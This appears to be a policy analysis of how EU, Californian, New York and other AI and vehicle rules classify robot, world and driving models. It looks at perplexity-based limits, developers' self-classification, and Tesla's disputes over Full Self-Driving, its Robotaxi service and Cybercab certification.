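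Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming the perplexity measure in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some real text zero probability. They expect auditors to catch anything that obvious, and worry more about legitimate changes, such as training a model to predict something other than the next token, where it may be unclear whether the company is cheating.

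Larsen and colleagues still support a limit as part of a broader set of rules. That seems right for language models, because an incomplete limit can slow some progress and labs could add other measures later. For robots and cars, however, there is often nothing to measure.

### What perplexity could register in the four cases

Perplexity works best for a large general model that can guide robots (Case 4), because such a model predicts text. Perplexity would reflect the general ability that lets a chat model write tools for a four-legged robot. But OpenAI measures it on code, and nobody has shown how closely a score on code correlates with physical reasoning. If the additional training behind Gemini Robotics ER 2 came after pretraining, it wouldn't change the base model's score.

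A robot or driving model built on a language model (Case 2) would likewise inherit its base model's score. A lab that exceeded the limit could be unable to supply a new base model to robot makers, but the limit wouldn't restrict what those companies did with an older one. Measuring perplexity after robot training could be worse than not measuring it, because a model that learns to move an arm may forget some of its language. It would then appear less capable by its text score just as it gained the ability to act.

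Another difficulty is that the formula applies to only part of Alpamayo. Perplexity can be measured for the network that writes its explanations, but not for the action expert, which doesn't produce a probability for each possible next token. Cosmos 3 Super (Case 3) has the same problem. Text perplexity could show improvement in its reasoning network but not in its video network, even if the video network became much better at simulating roads.

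A driving model that outputs only a path (Case 1) has no text score. The driving models in Waymo's scaling study predict movement tokens, so a researcher could calculate their perplexity on recorded traffic. But this perplexity wouldn't be comparable with a language model's score on OpenAI's code, because the two models choose among completely different tokens. Don't Worry About the Vase raises a milder version of this problem for language models, whose scores vary with how each company divides text into tokens.

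A separate limit based on driving data would avoid that comparison, but it would probably do harm, because limiting a car's ability to predict would limit how well it can anticipate a pedestrian stepping into the road.

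## Who decides whether a model is covered

Under nearly all the AI-specific rules, the company that builds a model is the first to decide whether the rules cover the model, which is called self-classification. A regulator can disagree later, but only if it has some reason to check.

Self-classification differs from self-certification, in which everyone already agrees that the rules apply and the company only vouches that it has met them. American carmakers, for example, certify that their cars meet federal safety standards. Self-classification also differs from plain non-compliance. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If it concludes that the model is too narrow to be general-purpose, it has classified the model, perhaps wrongly. If it accepts that the model is general-purpose but skips the adversarial tests, it is breaking the law. A wrong classification also tends to lead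 to violations, because the company ignores duties it has, but the mistake may be honest.

| Regime | Who decides first | Who can overrule | What the company must disclose | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | The model's provider | European Commission | A notification to the Commission above 10^25 FLOP | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
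| EU rules on high-risk AI in products | The system's provider | National authorities | No public notice of the decision | From August 2028, fines under the AI Act (Section A) or penalties under product law (Section B) |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Attorney general, through the courts | A safety framework (large developers) and transparency reports | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
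| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | Attorney general, through the courts | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The developer chooses whether to ask | Director of the NSA | Nothing public | None, because taking part is voluntary |
| China's generative AI measures | The company offering the service | Cyberspace Administration | A filing or registration for some public services | A warning, an order to correct, or suspension of the service |
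| Seoul commitments | The signatory | Nobody | A safety framework | Reputation |

Chinese regulators mainly need to know whether a company is offering a chatbot to the public, which anyone can check, but only people inside the company can see how many operations it took to train a model.

### Notifying the European Commission

A provider works out its own training compute. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, it can base the estimate on chip time or on the size of the network and its data, and the result should be accurate to within about 30%. That margin matters near a threshold. The earlier estimate for Cosmos 3 Super was 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and a 30% error could put the true figure as high as 1.1 × 10^25. Nvidia knows how much compute it used itself, but it built the model on Alibaba's Qwen, so part of the total depends on Alibaba's figures.

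A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that the model will reach it, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 52*. A company may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model exists. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that this is reasonable because developers plan large training runs and allocate the computing power in advance.

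When a provider notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A robot maker might argue that training on movement removed most of the base model's ability to write code or discuss chemistry. It would need test results to support this, because the Commission must reject arguments that aren't sufficiently substantiated. Article 52 doesn't suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

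The Commission can also designate a systemic-risk model if it learns of one it wasn't notified about. It can also designate a model using the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A provider can ask for a reassessment of a designation based on those criteria after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

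All of this assumes that the model is general-purpose. A company that decides its model is too narrow doesn't have to notify anyone, submit an argument or explain how it reached that view. This is the weak point for robots and cars, because generality is hardest to judge in Case 2 (a model built on a language model) and Case 3 (a world model). Following the European Commission's rule of thumb isn't a complete defence, since the Commission says it will always have to assess individual cases.

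The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A robotics start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, while the maximum for a company with a turnover of €100 billion would be €3 billion.

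The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently, so a provider that classifies its model carefully but wrongly may not be fined. But the Commission can also fine a provider for giving incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. A provider that is unsure whether its model is covered therefore has good reason to record its reasoning and compute estimate when it decides.

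### What counts as a safety component

Whether AI inside a product is covered usually depends on whether it is a "safety component". The provider makes this assessment and national market surveillance authorities supervise it, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026.

The European Union amended the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it passes either of two tests:

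- **Safety function:** its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- **Dangerous failure:** its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

Recital 7 of the amending regulation says that the provider determines the intended purpose. It adds that a system has no safety function if the provider intends it only for things like user assistance, automation or convenience. Taken alone, this would let a robot maker choose its product's category, because it could describe nearly any household robot as a convenience.

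The dangerous-failure test prevents a provider from avoiding coverage simply by describing its AI as a non-safety feature. The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, automation or convenience, but Article 6(1b) covers it anyway if its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's draft guidelines, which predate the amendment, already described the provider's control as "high" under the safety-function test and "lower" under the dangerous-failure test. The main evidence for a safety function is what the company wrote in its manuals and advertising, while the main evidence for a dangerous failure is the system's architecture and the ways it can fail.

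The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of a lift whose AI controls when the doors close. The AI is a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone, even though the maker may only want the lift to run efficiently. The draft also counts software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a higher bill.

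How a carmaker describes a system has little effect on whether it counts as a safety component. The draft treats lane assistance as one because it could steer the car into a collision, even if the maker offers it only to improve the driving experience. A driving model that outputs only a path (Case 1) can fail in the same way.

### A home robot's grasping model

Suppose a company sells a wheeled home robot with one arm. A neural network controls where the fingers go and how hard they squeeze. The company writes in the manual that the robot tidies up "for your convenience", and a separate controller stops the arm if it touches a person.

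1. **Does the grasping model have a safety function?** No. Its purpose is to pick things up, and the controller does the protecting.
2. **Could its failure endanger someone?** If the robot is weak and handles only socks and soft toys, probably not. If it carries kettles or kitchen knives, a bad grip could scald or cut someone. The controller doesn't help, because it reacts to contact with the arm and not to a falling kettle.
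3. **What if the robot only breaks crockery?** The general definition mentions property, but Article 6(1b) restores only AI that endangers "health and safety". A convenience feature that can do no more than smash plates is therefore probably outside.
4. **Does the robot need an outside assessment?** Unless product law requires one, the AI isn't high-risk even if it is a safety component. For a network that has stopped learning before sale, that may depend on the unsettled wording of the Machinery Regulation, or on whether the robot is legally an appliance.

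The maker could try to change the second answer by forbidding customers to use the robot with hot liquids. Under the draft guidelines, a company must describe such limits clearly and consistently in all its materials, and a line in the terms of service isn't enough if its marketing promotes the forbidden use. A marketing video of the robot making tea would therefore make the ban ineffective. This requirement concerns intended purpose, but the draft also says makers of home appliances should consider foreseeable use around children, who are unlikely to know about a ban in the terms of service.

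Some product laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it follows official standards. Under the draft, taking this option doesn't change whether the AI is high-risk.

The system is weaker on oversight, because nobody has to see a robot maker's assessment of whether its AI is a safety component. The Act has a separate list, in Annex III, of sensitive uses of AI such as recruitment. A provider that claims an exemption from high-risk status for one of these uses must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission's *Article 80* describes how authorities can then reclassify the system and require corrections. That procedure doesn't apply to safety components. An authority could still ask the robot maker for its technical file under product law, but would probably do so only after a complaint or an accident.

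The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were open for comment until 23 July 2026, so their examples may change.

### How a developer finds out in California and New York

In both states, a developer has to work out for itself whether its model is covered. It counts the operations used to train the model, judges whether the model is general enough, and adds its affiliates' revenue to its own. Neither state notifies developers or keeps a public list of frontier models, and neither has an equivalent of the EU's two-week notification requirement for models that cross the threshold. California's law applies once a developer starts training a frontier model, so the developer has to make this assessment from its training plans.

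California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of certain risk assessments. Officials can see from these documents which companies consider themselves large frontier developers, but not which companies have wrongly decided they aren't, unless a missing framework looks suspicious.

Outsiders can't easily spot such a gap, because a developer doesn't have to publish a framework for even a very capable model if training it took less than 10^26 FLOP. For a robot model built on another company's base model, an outsider would have to estimate the compute used in two training runs and then guess what "generality of output" means legally.

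The attorney general can investigate, and SB 53 protects some employees who report violations. An engineer who has seen the compute logs is probably a more realistic check than an official who relies on press releases. New York will also have an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The office could develop the expertise to question developers closely, but it too would first have to suspect a developer that hadn't identified itself. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027. The review could correct a poorly drafted definition, but it wouldn't identify developers that had misread the current one.

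### Does it matter that Tesla and SpaceXAI are separate companies?

Elon Musk runs both Tesla, which makes cars and is developing a humanoid robot, and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok language models. Whether keeping the companies separate reduces their duties depends on what Tesla does with Grok.

The separation doesn't matter for a driving network that outputs only controls, because the network is too narrow to meet the EU and state definitions whoever owns it. It also matters very little if a Tesla robot only sends requests to Grok over the internet (Case 4). SpaceXAI would have the model duties in either arrangement, and Tesla would be responsible for the robot.

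The separation could matter if Tesla trained Grok further to control a robot. If Tesla and Grok's developer were one company, the EU would treat the robot version as a later stage of the same model, with the same systemic-risk duties. As a separate company, Tesla would become a provider only if its further training used more than a third of the original training compute. For a base the size of Grok 4, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that threshold is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 1,700 times the compute used for the robot training of Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. With a base this large, the EU rule is more lenient than California's, which would set the threshold for Tesla's own training at 10^26 FLOP.

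Tesla's close relationship with SpaceXAI might even help it. Tesla could presumably ask SpaceXAI for Grok's training compute, but an unrelated company that couldn't find out or estimate the figure would have to use the Commission's fallback threshold, which is about 50 times lower than a third of Grok 4's total.

The Commission would also have a harder time treating a small robot model distilled from Grok as a later stage of Grok if a different company had trained the small model.

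Two provisions group related companies together, but neither has much effect here. California adds affiliates' revenue together, but Tesla and SpaceX each exceed $500 million on their own. The EU's Article 75, which decides when the Commission's AI Office supervises a system, treats companies in the same "undertaking" as one. It is doubtful that a shared chief executive makes two companies one undertaking, and the article exempts cars and most robots.

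The separation between Tesla and SpaceXAI can reduce the duties for a robot model adapted from Grok, but it doesn't change SpaceXAI's duties for Grok. If Tesla builds Grok into its products, SpaceXAI must also give Tesla documentation, a duty that wouldn't exist within a single company. Musk founded xAI as a separate company in 2023, before the EU, California or New York had passed these laws, so the structure isn't evidence that he was trying to avoid them.

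### Would anyone know if a company mislabelled a model?

Public documents are unlikely to reveal whether a provider has deliberately mislabelled a robot or driving model. Providers send their notifications, incident reports and safety frameworks to the Commission through a confidential platform. A decision that a model is too narrow, or that a grasping network isn't a safety component, normally stays in the company's files. A robot model might be missing from the published list of systemic-risk models because it is too small, too narrow, still in the laboratory or wrongly classified, and the list doesn't show which.

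A lack of known cases would therefore be weak evidence that no company has mislabelled a model. If someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that at least one company has done so, and such a case would become public one time in ten, hearing of no case should lower the estimate only to about 47%. These numbers are invented, but the estimate can't move far while discovery is so unlikely.

Cases have also had little time to arise. The Commission has been able to fine model providers for only four months, New York's law hasn't taken effect, and the high-risk rules for products are almost two years away. No robot maker has yet had to act on a decision that its AI is a safety component under the Act.

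The public evidence tends to have an innocent explanation. Google DeepMind forbids safety-critical use of Gemini Robotics ER 2, and the AI Act gives developers a legal reason to write such terms. Under Article 25(2), the original provider of an AI system must give documents and technical access to a customer who turns it into a high-risk system, unless the provider clearly ruled out that use. This exception could spare a developer some work if a customer put its system in a surgical robot. It is irrelevant to cars and factory robots because they are Section B products, to which Article 25 doesn't apply.

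Most developers of robot and driving models also have little motive to mislabel them. The maker of a path-only driving model has no frontier duties to avoid, and below 10^25 FLOP the duties are too light to justify risking a €15 million fine. The motive is strongest just above 10^25 FLOP. Few robot or world models are near that threshold today, so regulators could reasonably start by asking the developers of those few for their compute estimates.

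## How firms have classified their own driving systems

Disputes about driving systems are much better documented in public than disputes about frontier models, because outsiders can film a car, ride in it and read what its maker promises customers. Most of the public record on the driving-system disputes concerns Tesla.

### Why the maker's intention sets the level

Assigning an SAE level to a feature means working out what role its maker intended the human to have. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, quote the relevant clause in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021). Under section 8.2 of J3016, the level "corresponds to the feature's production design intent". Under the same clause, a Level 4 feature on a test car remains Level 4, rather than becoming Level 2, even though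 a test driver has to supervise it.

Suppose two companies run the same neural network in the same model of car on the same street, each with a person behind the wheel. One is developing a robotaxi and plans to remove the person once the software is good enough. The other sells a feature that customers must always supervise. The cars drive identically, but the first is Level 4 and the second is Level 2. California's autonomous vehicle rules start at Level 3, so only the robotaxi company needs a permit there.

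This approach makes sense because nobody can tell from watching a car for an hour who is supposed to deal with a failure, and a company shouldn't be able to avoid the Level 4 rules just because its Level 4 system drives badly. But the main evidence of a maker's intention is what the maker says, and the maker may tell regulators one thing and customers another.

### Uber in San Francisco

In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in cars it called self-driving, with an employee ready to take over. It had no state testing permit. California's statute covers technology that can drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator", and Uber argued that the statute didn't apply because its cars still needed monitoring.

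Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes about automated driving, criticised Uber at the time. His main reason, which he repeats in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021), is that the legislature wrote rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver on board. Those rules would never apply if having a driver monitor the car put it outside the statute.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also rejected Uber's argument. It revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week, and Uber obtained a testing permit the following year. The dispute ended without a court ruling on what the statute meant.

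### Tesla's city-driving feature

Tesla released a test version of its city-driving feature, part of a package called Full Self-Driving (FSD), to a few customers in late 2020. In letters to the DMV that November and December, it described the feature as Level 2 driver assistance, saying the car couldn't perform the whole driving task. By September 2021, about 2,000 customers were reportedly testing it.

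Widen and Koopman (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, argued that states should treat the test version as Level 3 or 4. Their argument, as they summarise it for JURIST, has four steps:

1. Tesla's website said the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". That describes Level 4, or Level 3 if the driver must still take over after a failure.
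2. The level depends on design intent, so a supervising customer doesn't lower it. The cars were therefore autonomous vehicles under California's rules.
3. Only a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees may test an autonomous vehicle, and a designee drives the manufacturer's cars. Tesla's customers were driving their own.
4. The programme therefore wasn't legally testing. It was a "deployment", which needs a separate permit that Tesla didn't appear to have sought. Tesla's existing permit to test with a driver didn't cover it.

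Widen and Koopman also thought Tesla had worded its letters carefully. The November letter described what the software could do at the time but not what Tesla intended it to become. The December letter called the "final release" Level 2 without giving a level for the test version.

The first step of Widen and Koopman's argument is its weak point. Tesla's website also said that unsupervised use would depend on much greater reliability and on regulatory approval. The test version was Level 4 under section 8.2 if it was an early form of a Level 4 feature, but Level 2 if it was a Level 2 feature that Tesla hoped to replace with something better. Tesla's statements fit both descriptions. Later events give Widen and Koopman some support. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025) notes that Tesla had publicly announced an automated driving system based on its supervised one.

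Smith reached a similar conclusion from the statute. He distinguished a system's functional level, which is what its developer thinks it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will do. Smith agreed with Tesla that FSD was functionally driver assistance. But Tesla was using selected customers to develop a system meant to drive unsupervised. Smith argued that such a system already has the "capability" to drive without a human, though it cannot yet do so safely, much as some children can drive a car.

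Smith also mentions that the DMV's regulations at the time referred to an older version of J3016, which lacked the sentence about test drivers and Level 2. This helps Tesla, because Widen and Koopman were quoting the 2021 version, so a central part of their argument relied on wording that California hadn't yet adopted.

In January 2022, Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* reported that the department was re-evaluating whether its autonomous vehicle rules covered FSD. The DMV did not reclassify the system, and state officials still treated it as Level 2 in 2026. Tesla's classification is a disputed interpretation on which neither the DMV nor a court has formally ruled.

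### The ruling on Tesla's names

Widen and Koopman had warned Tesla that if it denied FSD was meant to be Level 4, the name "Full Self-Driving" would be misleading. The DMV later won a case against Tesla on the ground that the name was misleading.

On 16 December 2025, the California DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla broke state law by using the misleading names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for driver assistance (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving", and it then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February 2026, the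 DMV confirmed that Tesla would keep both licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

This is the only case in which California formally found a violation by Tesla, but the violation was in its advertising. The DMV objected to a sentence on Tesla's website that Widen and Koopman had taken as evidence that the system was Level 4. The DMV treated the sentence as false because cars with these features couldn't operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla published it and still couldn't in 2025. The ruling is therefore consistent with Tesla's description of what its cars can do, and it doesn't address whether an ambition to remove the driver should count in classifying a system.

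The judge also placed Tesla's choice of names in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek (2026). Tesla could hardly say that the industry had no settled meaning for "self-driving", since Smith's *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* documents a broad consensus, shared by Tesla, that the term is correct only for a system whose user doesn't need to pay attention. China's industry ministry had warned carmakers about similar advertising a few months before the California hearing.

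### A "Robotaxi" with a limousine permit

Tesla also sells rides in the San Francisco Bay Area through a service it calls Robotaxi, with a person behind the wheel who is legally the driver. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, has given Tesla a charter permit, the kind a limousine company holds. Pat Tsen, a senior CPUC official, said in March 2026 that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service", according to *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms*, an article on the electric vehicle trade site EVXL.

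Tesla had told the CPUC much the same in a February filing, acknowledging that its services in the Bay Area and in Austin, Texas, used a Level 2 system with human drivers in the cars. It also argued that it should be free to market the service with words such as "driverless" and "Robotaxi".

Tesla's use of the limousine category is lawful, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which knows how the service works, agrees with the classification. The filing shows that Tesla wanted to be regulated as a limousine company while advertising itself as a robotaxi company. That is a reason to be sceptical of its marketing, but it isn't evidence that Tesla misled the CPUC about the cars.

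The classification affects what a company must report in California, which requires companies with autonomous vehicle permits to file a good deal of information. Tesla files none of the reports below for its Level 2 system.

| Report | Goes to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case description | DMV | Argument and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk |
| Crash reports | DMV | Crashes on public roads, even under manual control |
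| System failures in testing | DMV | Malfunctions after which a test driver had to take over |
| Operating data | DMV | Regular data, monthly or quarterly |
| Answers to information requests | DMV | Details of particular incidents on public roads |
| Trip data | CPUC | Location of each trip and miles travelled |
| Stoppages | CPUC | Vehicles stuck for over two minutes or needing remote intervention |

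The DMV makes some of this public, so the classification also affects what journalists and researchers can find out. Makers of Level 2 systems must still report certain crashes to the federal government.

### California's 2026 rules

California's DMV rewrote its autonomous vehicle rules in 2026 in ways relevant to these disputes. Its *Order to Adopt* defines a vehicle as autonomous if it is "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Level 3, 4 or 5. Having someone monitor the system doesn't affect whether a vehicle counts as an autonomous test vehicle under the rules, so Uber's 2016 argument would now fail under their wording. The rules also refer to the 2021 version of J3016, which includes the sentence about test drivers.

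The department can now use "any relevant information" to decide what level a vehicle has reached. Its examples are manufacturer demonstrations, reports from other agencies and media sources. A customer's video or a chief executive's promise to investors could therefore count as evidence against the company's own classification.

It's less clear whether "designed with the goal" covers Tesla's supervised system. Tesla plainly wants to remove the driver eventually. If that aim is enough, many driver-assistance systems might need a permit, including systems in cars that customers already own. If the goal has to be for the feature now in the car, Tesla can still answer that this feature is for supervised driving. The DMV has not announced a decision applying the new wording to Tesla.

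The new rules also changed what permit holders report. Companies used to report every disengagement, meaning each time someone or something switched the automated system off. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that those reports included routine and precautionary interventions and gave little useful insight into safety. Companies now report only takeovers that follow a system failure. They also have to describe a safety case that covers, among other things, the risks specific to machine learning. The maker of a Level 2 system avoids these reports, which are less tedious than the old ones but probably more informative.

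### The case for calling it driver assistance

Tesla's classification has a good defence, and the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gives most of it in explaining why it approved a European version of FSD. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel. A driver who keeps looking away gets warnings and is eventually locked out of the system for a time. The driver must stay in control and remains responsible for the car.

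A higher level could be dangerous if drivers took it as permission to look away. The permit rules also fit privately owned cars poorly. They assume that a company runs its own fleet with drivers it has chosen, but a single federal investigation of FSD covers about 3.2 million Teslas, according to EVXL. BMW and Ford also sell hands-off systems that work on motorways, according to RDW, and few people would call those cars autonomous.

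The defence depends on people supervising well, which they can do only if they know when the system is not working properly. The same federal investigation concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which FSD did not detect that glare, fog or dust had impaired its cameras and did not alert the driver.

On balance, the defence works for a finished feature sold for supervised use, but less well for the test programme of 2020 and 2021, in which Tesla chose the customers and warned them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". A company that uses drivers to find faults in software it hopes to run without them is doing what California's testing rules were written to cover, even if the software only assists drivers for now.

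### The Cybercab

Tesla can't classify its Cybercab as Level 2, because the car has no steering wheel or pedals. The dispute is instead about Tesla's self-certification. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of the cars on 3 September 2026, after certifying that they met all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, which it estimates covers 1,000 vehicles.

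Carmakers normally certify their own vehicles, as Stan notes in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026), but they certify only that a car meets the standards that apply to it. If Tesla decided that a standard written for human drivers doesn't apply to a driverless car, it didn't have to show that the Cybercab met that standard. Such a decision is a form of self-classification, and NHTSA is examining how far the certification depended on decisions of this kind.

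The braking standard requires a foot control for the brakes, and Tesla's Cybercab has no brake pedal. According to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla will probably argue that such rules were never meant for a car that does all the driving itself. NHTSA is rewriting eight sets of requirements, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, and insists that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes. This weakens Tesla's argument somewhat, because NHTSA would have less need to rewrite the standards if they already didn't apply. Tesla could reply that the agency is only removing doubt.

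A week after opening the inquiry, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that it had to answer under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. One request concerned temporary controls. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) explains that if Tesla fitted such controls to certify the car and then removed them, it might have broken a separate rule against disabling required equipment. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. It responded, but the public version is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential. NHTSA has announced no outcome, so this reading remains disputed.

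Amazon's Zoox tried the same route first. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that in 2022 Zoox certified its own vehicle, which had no manual controls. NHTSA questioned the certification, and after about two years of stalemate Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. Its petition, which NHTSA (2026) published for comment in March, covered requirements in eight safety standards. The agency granted the exemption at the end of July 2026, and it lasts until 31 July 2028. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, Zoox must keep reporting data as a condition of the exemption.

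Zoox is now using a lawful category, which gives it legal certainty but limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year. Elon Musk wants to build millions of Cybercabs, far more than that cap would allow. Tesla therefore has an obvious commercial reason to prefer its own reading of the standards, though that reading could still be correct.

An exemption also wouldn't have settled whether the Cybercab drives well. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) explains that NHTSA's exemption decisions cover the vehicle's performance, such as whether it stops as quickly as a car with a brake pedal, but not the overall safety of the driving software.

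### Approval in Europe

Under Europe's type-approval system, a carmaker still chooses what kind of approval to apply for, and Tesla applied for approval of FSD Supervised as driver assistance. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, tested the system for more than a year and a half and approved it in April 2026, initially only for the Netherlands. RDW states that a car with FSD Supervised is not self-driving. It also warns that the European and American versions of the software aren't comparable, so its approval provides little information about Teslas in California.

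Tesla's FSD Supervised is officially classed as driver assistance but doesn't fully fit the rules for it. The main rule, UN Regulation 171, relies on fixed limits and repeatable tests, which are hard to apply to an end-to-end network. RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objects in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system appears to go beyond even the planned amendments to Regulation 171. ETSC is mainly worried about hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the car starts by itself.

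Germany's transport ministry considered the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the driver has to pay attention at all times. Tesla offered to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving". Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, describes this as part of a deal in which Germany supports EU-wide approval. Tesla and Germany also agreed that the system could exceed the speed limit by up to 10%, compared with a reported 50% for the version approved in the Netherlands. In the United States, Tesla still sells "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

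A Reuters investigation raised doubts about the Dutch review, drawing on hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and European regulators. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reports Reuters' findings that Tesla repeatedly tried to make the review less intensive and had some success in setting the terms of the testing. Five experts who read the emails were concerned about the impartiality of RDW, the Dutch regulator. RDW answered that it assesses every manufacturer objectively and that contact with manufacturers is routine.

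Seven traffic-safety researchers also examined the studies Tesla sent to regulators and found that the studies couldn't support Tesla's claims. Tesla had compared its own professional drivers using FSD with ordinary owners driving manually. The FSD cars had covered too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla compared events such as honking and hard braking instead. Honking is a poor sign of danger, and the link between hard braking and crashes isn't well established.

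These findings concern how well the authority checked the system's safety. They don't show that driver assistance was the wrong category, and a biased review of a correctly classified system would be just as worrying. So far, the use of the category in the European case is lawful, but there are serious questions about the review.

EU governments still have to vote on extending the approval to the whole bloc. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, counted 12 of 27 countries in favour in late November, three fewer than Tesla needs. The committee's meeting has moved to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

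The vote could also affect other carmakers, because one company's choice of category could help redefine that category for all of them. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that if the exemption is authorised, the Commission must then take steps to adapt the general rules, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171.

### How far the record applies to frontier rules

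None of these disputes was about a frontier AI rule. Reclassifying FSD from Level 2 to Level 4 would change Tesla's duties in California. It wouldn't change the compute used to train the network or the range of tasks it can do, so the network's status under the EU's model rules or California's SB 53 would stay the same.

There is more evidence on whether companies put systems outside the rules on purpose. Tesla described the same system differently to regulators and customers, and a judge found that the ambiguity was intentional. But the DMV found that Tesla had overstated what its cars could do. To avoid a frontier rule, a company would have to do the reverse and persuade a regulator that its model was less capable or less general than it was. The California rulings don't show Tesla doing that.

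Not all firms have taken Tesla's approach. Waymo operates under California's autonomous vehicle permits and files the reports they require, and Zoox dropped its own interpretation of the federal standards.

The problem of design intent could recur under SB 53 because its definition also depends partly on what a model was designed for. If a robot maker described its model differently to the attorney general and to investors, a sensible answer would be to let the regulator weigh everything the company has said publicly, as California's new vehicle rules do. A compute threshold avoids the problem of intent, but outsiders cannot observe a training run as they can a car on a public road.

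Regulators would probably find such a case harder than Tesla's. Customer videos, published letters and detailed legal analysis have been available in the dispute over FSD since 2021, yet California still hasn't formally ruled on whether the test version was Level 2.

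## Whether vehicle and machinery law covers the risks that frontier rules address

A driving model can fall outside a frontier law without leaving anyone worse off. To show that the omission does harm, a critic needs four premises:

1. Robot and driving models fall outside the definitions in frontier rules.
2. They carry risks of the kind those rules address.
3. Vehicle and machinery law doesn't deal with those risks.
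4. Extending frontier rules to these models would reduce the risks.

All four claims have to be true of the same model. An argument that supports the first with a small driving network, the second with a large general model and the third with a household robot doesn't describe any actual machine.

### Which models are outside, and what harm they could do

The first premise is true of a driving model that outputs only a path (Case 1). It is only partly true of models built on language models (Case 2) and of world models (Case 3). The two state laws don't cover these models for now, but EU law can cover them at least partly. The premise is false for a large general model that can also guide robots (Case 4), if that model took enough compute to train.

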